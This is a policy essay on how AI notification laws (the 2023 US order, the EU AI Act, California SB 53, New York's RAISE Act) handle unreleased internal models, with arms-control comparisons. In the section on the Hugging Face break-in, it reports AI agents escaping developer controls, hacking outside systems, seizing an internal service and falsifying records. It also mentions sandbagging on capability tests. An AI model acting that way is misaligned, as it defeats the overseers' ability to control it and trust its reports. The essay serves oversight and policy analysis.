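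An auditor would also need to check that the company has declared all its models. An auditor who tested only the models the company provided could miss others, as IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme. To reduce this risk, the auditor could compare the company's list of models with its records of chip use, much as inspectors checked South Africa's uranium records. A large amount of unexplained computing would be a reason to ask for more information.

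The schedule makes this harder to arrange. The companies have to hire auditors a month before the government's minimum standards are due, so they may sign contracts before anyone has decided what the auditors should be able to see. They could leave room to expand the contracts later. The Accord's deadlines also apply only to the six companies that agreed to them. Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, is not one of the six.

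## What notification laws require and what they miss

The White House Accord is voluntary, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report on their most powerful models. Neither state law requires a company to notify the government merely because a new model exists. The duties they impose depend mainly on how much compute the company used and whether it has released the model, so a company that trains a system efficiently and keeps it in-house can avoid most of them.

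### The American rule of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned runs. They had to describe the training, their protections against theft, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second.

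The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Anyone who wilfully refused risked a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

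The duty began when a company planned to train a model, so it applied whether or not the company meant to release it. But the government had little time to learn whether the reports were useful. Grok-3, probably the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, came out a month after the revocation.

### The European Union's two-week notice

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks once a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" or the developer knows it will. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has these capabilities. Developers usually set a compute budget before training, so the notice could arrive before the model is finished. The developer may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can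 also designate a model that nobody reported, and it must publish a list of designated models while protecting trade secrets. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to a model that a company only uses itself. An explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, called a recital, exempts a developer's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category that includes those above 10^25 operations. On this reading, a company that builds such a model into an internal coding tool has to notify the Commission.

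The wording of the Act gives companies several grounds to argue that it doesn't cover models they use only internally. Apollo Research notes that the Act covers AI systems when a company sells them or puts them into service, but mentions only selling for general-purpose models. Its definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Another exemption covers models developed and used solely for scientific research, and a company could argue that automating AI research qualifies. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, consider this exemption narrow, and a model that also writes code for the company's products would be unlikely to qualify. An American company could also argue that it never used the model in Europe. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter updated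 in May 2026, sets out the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which copies most of SB 53's wording, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to large developers, meaning those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

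Both laws require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a frontier model, but they define deployment as making the model available to someone outside the company. For internal models, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, normally every three months. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

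Neither law requires the summary to list the models in use, so a company could apparently assess them all together. Kwon and Casper point out that the states receive no underlying test results and that neither law defines when a model is being used "extensively" within the company, which is when the company's safety plan must provide for a review. A company that finishes a model the day after sending a summary can use it for almost three months before the next one is due. In California, it can also choose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the state has to agree to the change.

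Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when a developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. If lives are in imminent danger, both states require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but both laws provide fines only for large ones. Safe Superintelligence has not released a model, so it may earn too little to count as large. If so, it would not have to send the states summaries and could not be fined under these provisions for concealing an incident.

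New York also requires large developers to file a statement naming the company, its main owners and its contacts, and to renew it every two years. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, companies that don't file face a fine of $1,000 a day, and the state will publish a list of those that do. The state will then know which companies to watch, but not which models they have.

| | US rule of 2023 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
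|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | In force; fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Planned or actual training above 10^26 operations; large clusters | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Model above 10^26 operations; summaries only from large developers | As in California, if the model has a link to New York |
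| What to report | Training, security, weights, test results | Evidence that the model meets the test; serious incidents | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents; a report at release | As in California, plus a company statement |
| To whom | Commerce Department | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services; the public at release | Department of Financial Services; the public at release |
| When | Quarterly, under the unfinished rule | Notice within two weeks | Summaries about every three months; incidents within 15 days | Summaries about every three months; incidents within 72 hours |
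| Published? | No | A list of models | Release reports; anonymised incident data from 2027 | Release reports; list of companies; anonymised incident data from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000, a year in prison or both | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Model never released | Covered | Disputed | Partly covered | Partly covered |

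### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell officials about a model that a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general or federal authorities that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. It also bars contracts that prevent these disclosures. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to retaliation against them, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

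These rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who uses a hidden model every day but has no safety role must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and keeping a model secret may not be illegal. The rules also don't protect disclosures to journalists, so they would not have covered the insiders who told Axios about unreleased models in November 2026.

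New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law treats theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model as critical safety incidents only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but the break-in fell far short of the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

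Another category in SB 53 comes closer to applying. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents evaded its controls and falsified some records, but they were taking a hacking test at the time, and the falsified records that investigators found came from small experiments. A hacking test is arguably not designed to make a model deceive its developer. But the developer first decides whether an event qualifies, and the state may never hear of one that the developer judges too minor.

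A wider definition would not have sped up disclosure in July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and told the public the next day, while SB 53 would have given it until 4 August. A wider definition would have made more difference in May and June, when staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI did. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these triggered the law either.

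On 21 August OpenAI, which had lobbied against the original SB 53 bill, asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

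OpenAI's definition fits the attack on Hugging Face well, but it would exclude events that harm only the developer, such as the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own internal service in early July. That event was a useful warning of what came next. A company could also meet a duty to monitor its models without telling the state that the models exist.

OpenAI may also gain commercially from stricter rules. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, suggests in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that smaller competitors might find the costs harder to absorb. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Those costs are a reason to exempt small companies from expensive monitoring, but a short report after a break-in would cost them much less.

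### Who checks the reports

Large developers must follow the safety plans they publish, and in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to do so. In its plan, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company gave no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal plan, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

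The Midas Project could make this complaint because the plan and the reports on the released models were public. Nobody outside the state government can base a similar complaint on the confidential summaries about internal models. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, also pointed out that companies write their own rules, so they can reduce the risk of a violation by promising less.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance with SB 53 and must depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is more optimistic about the law. It describes SB 53 as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence that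 the government can verify. It calls the law a critical first step, but says that California needs better independent testing, enough information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

"Trust but verify" describes the statute's aim, but the statute gives the emergency office no power to enter a company or demand its test results. The report's contributors know the subject well, though several now work for organisations with a stake in it. One has joined the emergency office, another Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is now at OpenAI.

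Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The bill gives auditors rights of access and requires publication of audit results, according to BillTrack50's summary. Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

Fines add little pressure. Suppose hiding a model is worth *V* to a company and the state has a chance *d* of finding out. A fine *F* deters the company only if

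*dF* > *V*.

If hiding a model is worth $50 million to a company and the chance of discovery is 25%, the fine has to exceed $200 million to deter it. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation. The EU could fine a company $200 million if its turnover were about $6.7 billion. A scandal might hurt the company more than either fine, but only if someone discovers the model.

### A model that slips through

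Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue has trained several frontier models. It then trains a new one from scratch with 8 × 10^24 operations, using much better methods. The new model is an excellent AI researcher. The company uses it only to design its successor and tells nobody.

The 2023 American rule would not have required a report on this model, because training it took fewer than 10^26 operations. But if the company had a cluster of about 100,000 H100 chips, which can together perform 10^20 operations per second, it would have had to report that hardware, and officials would have known where to ask questions.

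The model's size would not trigger a notice under the EU AI Act. The company might still have to notify the Commission, because the underlying test is about capabilities, but the company itself would have to decide that its model met that test. The Commission could designate the model if it somehow learned of it, and the company could then argue that the Act does not cover internal use.

In California, the company would not have to provide a summary of this model's risks, and it would be encouraged but not required to report incidents. The whistleblower rules would still apply, because they protect employees of frontier developers who report dangers from broadly capable models of any size. A safety employee could therefore warn the attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe that the model might, for example, escape control and cause a catastrophe. The model's skill at AI research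 would not be enough by itself, because it is not on the law's list of dangers. In New York, the company would have no obligations for this model, and the employee would have no whistleblower protection under the RAISE Act.

But if the company made the model by further training one of its frontier models, California and New York would both treat it as a frontier model, because they count the earlier compute as well. Even then, the states would receive only a general summary of any risk assessment and might not learn that this particular model existed.

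Such cases will become more common if training keeps getting more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the European threshold. California's technology department must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

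### Advance notice in arms control

Governments have told rivals about dangerous activities in advance for decades. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of every test launch of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours beforehand, giving the date, the launch area and the expected area of impact. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep giving these notices.

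The agreement works largely because both sides benefit from it and cheating is obvious. A country that sees an unexpected launch may think it is under attack, which endangers both countries. The notice reveals little about how the missile works, and satellites and radars would detect an unannounced launch within minutes. A training run produces nothing so visible, so a government could expect to hide an unannounced one for much longer.

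A notice also has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the message never reached the radar crews. They raised an alarm, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. An agency that receives a company's report on a new model could make the same mistake by not passing the report to the officials who would have to respond.

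The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to what AI rules would need, because it covers ordinary companies as well as weapons. Members had to declare their stockpiles within 30 days of joining, and they report every year on certain industrial chemicals. Inspectors visit declared sites, and a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" almost anywhere, though no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. By July 2023, members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

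Several things made it easier for states to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most armies no longer valued chemical weapons much, and each government could see that inspectors were checking its rivals too. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, so chemical companies had a reason to want their governments to join. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes. Its declaration turned out to be incomplete, as did Libya's, which a new government corrected in 2011 after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi. The treaty was therefore much better at getting rid of declared weapons than at finding hidden ones, a problem inspectors also had in Iraq.

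The convention's thresholds are a useful model for AI because they vary with how dangerous the chemical is. A laboratory can make up to 100 grams a year of the most dangerous agents for research without declaring it, while a factory can make up to 30 tonnes of phosgene, a common industrial chemical. The biological threshold in the 2023 American rule worked similarly. But lists go out of date. The treaty's lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. Its ban covered them all along, because it applies to any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. An AI law could likewise combine a compute threshold with a general duty to report dangerous abilities in systems of any size.

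### Keeping reports confidential

Confidentiality can make people more willing to report. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study what they call disclosure dilemmas. A government may have evidence that another country is cheating on a treaty but keep quiet because sharing the evidence would expose its spies. A company may have data that would settle a trade dispute but fear that competitors will see it. Carnegie and Carson find that governments and companies share more when an international organisation can protect what it receives. The IAEA, for example, got more intelligence from governments after it improved its ability to handle secrets.

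The confidentiality in SB 53 and the RAISE Act may lead companies to report more. A company that expects its report to become public will write as little as possible, and its lawyers will remove anything a plaintiff could use. It may describe a weakness in detail if it trusts the agency. California also restricts reports on internal use to staff who need to see them.

Carnegie and Carson recognise that secrecy makes an organisation harder to hold to account, and that powerful governments may share only what suits them. Companies can also be selective about what they share, and outsiders cannot correct an agency that depends on those companies for its facts. The EU's published list is a reasonable compromise because the public learns that a model exists while the Commission keeps the technical details. California and New York could publish a similar list without revealing anything about how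 the models work.

### The case against mandatory notice

Whatever a company tells the government may leak, as opponents argue. A US government employee accidentally exposed access to dozens of xAI's models in 2025, and a reporter learned the main points of the White House's unpublished framework within a day. But a summary of risks is far less useful to a thief than access to a model. The government can further limit the damage from a leak by letting companies leave out their training methods and the location of the weights. The 2023 rule was riskier because it required companies to report how they protected their weights.

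A related fear is that a central file of reports would give spies a list of targets. Spies already know the names of the leading companies, so they will learn almost nothing from New York's public list. A list of unreleased models and their strengths would be more useful to them because it would show which company's servers to attack first. Foreign intelligence services may already have this information from their own sources, but criminals probably do not. An agency should therefore keep the detailed reports on computers with no internet connection.

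Another common complaint is the burden on companies, though the laws now in place are modest. Frazier and Thierer argue in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that costly state rules will hold back American innovation, and industry groups including TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Different rules in many states could waste a lot of effort. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators dropped the most disputed parts of the earlier bill, SB 1047, such as a required "kill switch". Even if a company at the $500 million revenue threshold spent $5 million a year on ten full-time staff to write its reports, that would be 1% of its revenue. The American Enterprise Institute usually favours free markets, and its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right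 starting point.

One national rule would address much of the complaint about duplication, and both states' laws already let them accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal law. But Congress has not passed such a law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would let officials demand a company's code and weights, but Kwon and Casper found that its enforcement would begin only when a company released a model.

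Companies can also design their models to stay below a threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold would eventually cover routine models and miss smaller, more efficient ones. This is a good argument against relying on compute alone, but a weaker one against mandatory notice, because legislators could add other triggers. The America First Policy Institute, for example, proposes covering any system that matches the company's previous best on classified tests. A company could still deliberately underperform on those tests, so officials would have to run some of them.

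The hardest objection to answer is that these laws do not bind foreign governments. A Chinese military laboratory will not report to California, and if American companies have to reveal their progress while Chinese ones do not, China could gain. The laws also do little to constrain American and European governments. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, while the EU AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. An American or European government could therefore have a secret model that these laws do not cover.

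The objection that disclosure helps foreign rivals is stronger against public disclosure than against confidential reports to a company's own government, which don't help rivals unless they leak. A government also can't truthfully tell other countries what its companies have built, or promise to limit those systems, if it doesn't know about them. If states ever agreed to notify one another about their most powerful models, as they do about missile launches, companies would first have to notify their own governments.
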